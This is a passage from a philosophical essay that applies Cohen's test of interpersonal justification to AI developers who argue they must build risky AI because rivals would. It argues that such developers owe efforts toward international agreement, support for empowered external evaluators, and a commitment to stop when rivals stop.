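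Even an individual government can take another's refusal as given only to the extent that it didn't provoke the refusal and couldn't change it. A government that wrecked the talks last year may be right that no agreement is available this year, and its new leaders may have to plan on that basis, but the lack of an agreement doesn't justify its having wrecked the talks.

States might object that they don't owe each other justifications. Cohen recalls that British governments in the 1960s planned around the reactions of Swiss bankers but didn't call on them to behave better, because the bankers were foreigners. He leaves open whether rich and poor countries, for example, should form a community whose members owe each other justifications. But a government that builds risky AI endangers its own citizens too, and the objection hardly excuses it from justifying itself to them.

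### Whether the speaker matters

An actualist can reply that none of this changes which act is best. The parents should pay no matter who tells them to. If A lowers the risk from 20% to 15% by building AI, it does so even if it is a hypocrite, and making A stop because of its hypocrisy would raise the risk for everyone.

Cohen could accept most of this. He is testing a justification, and he allows that a policy can be right without a comprehensive one. Laws that punish crime, for example, are justified only because some people do what they shouldn't.

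The reply also assumes that the speaker and the listener have the same options. The parents can pay or refuse, but the kidnapper can also let the child go, and an actualist will tell him to do that because it is his best option. So when a government argues that it has to build because there will be no agreement, its main mistake may be failing to consider proposing one. On this reading, asking who is speaking helps to find missing options, and actualists have as much reason to ask as anyone.

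Cohen and the actualist do disagree about Eddie. Cohen says people can't treat their own choices as given, whereas an actualist lets Eddie do so when nothing he intends today would keep the factory open. This is the excuse objection again. Cohen's test makes the excuse sound worse but doesn't add a new argument to the objection.

Another defense is that anyone in the speaker's position would do the same. Cohen answers that a slave needn't be impressed when his master says this. But he grants that people may pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent even when others lose by it. A company could use that to defend making an ordinary profit, but it is a very weak defense of exposing everyone to a risk of death.

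### What a developer would still owe

Suppose a developer passes these tests because it is more careful than its rivals, they would build anyway, and stopping alone would raise the risk. It would still have duties that follow from its own argument.

The developer would have to seek an agreement, because it can't offer the lack of one as its reason for building while doing nothing to bring one about. Amodei has done some of this. In September he asked the UN Security Council to start with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then to build ways for governments to check on one another. An actualist might say that a developer needn't lobby if it knows lobbying is hopeless, and that is right, but a company that has never tried has little evidence that it is hopeless and benefits from believing so. The duty to seek an agreement also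 rules out working against one in private while publicly regretting its absence.

The developer would also have to support verification, since distrust is one reason its rivals keep building. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are meant to help with this, but Karpf doubts that they will. He says bank supervisors have power because the law requires banks to admit them. Without such a law, he argues, the evaluators will either depend on the industry's money or earn far less than the engineers they work beside and eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen. If he is right, inviting evaluators in isn't enough, and the developer should ask for a law that gives them powers it can't take away.

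Finally, it would have to stop when the others do. Once B has stopped, stopping is also the better option by A's own figures, so the argument that permitted A to build now requires it to stop. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. Roytburg notes that this undercuts the industry's usual claim that it can't escape the race.

Amodei's condition that a pause be global can be reasonable, but it could also become impossible to meet, because there will nearly always be some developer that hasn't stopped. If the only one left is a year behind, A can't cite that developer as a reason to keep building today, though A could cite it as a reason to resume before it catches up. A should therefore say in advance whose stopping would be enough. Once B has stopped, A will be close to winning and will have a strong incentive to cite another rival as a reason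 to keep building.
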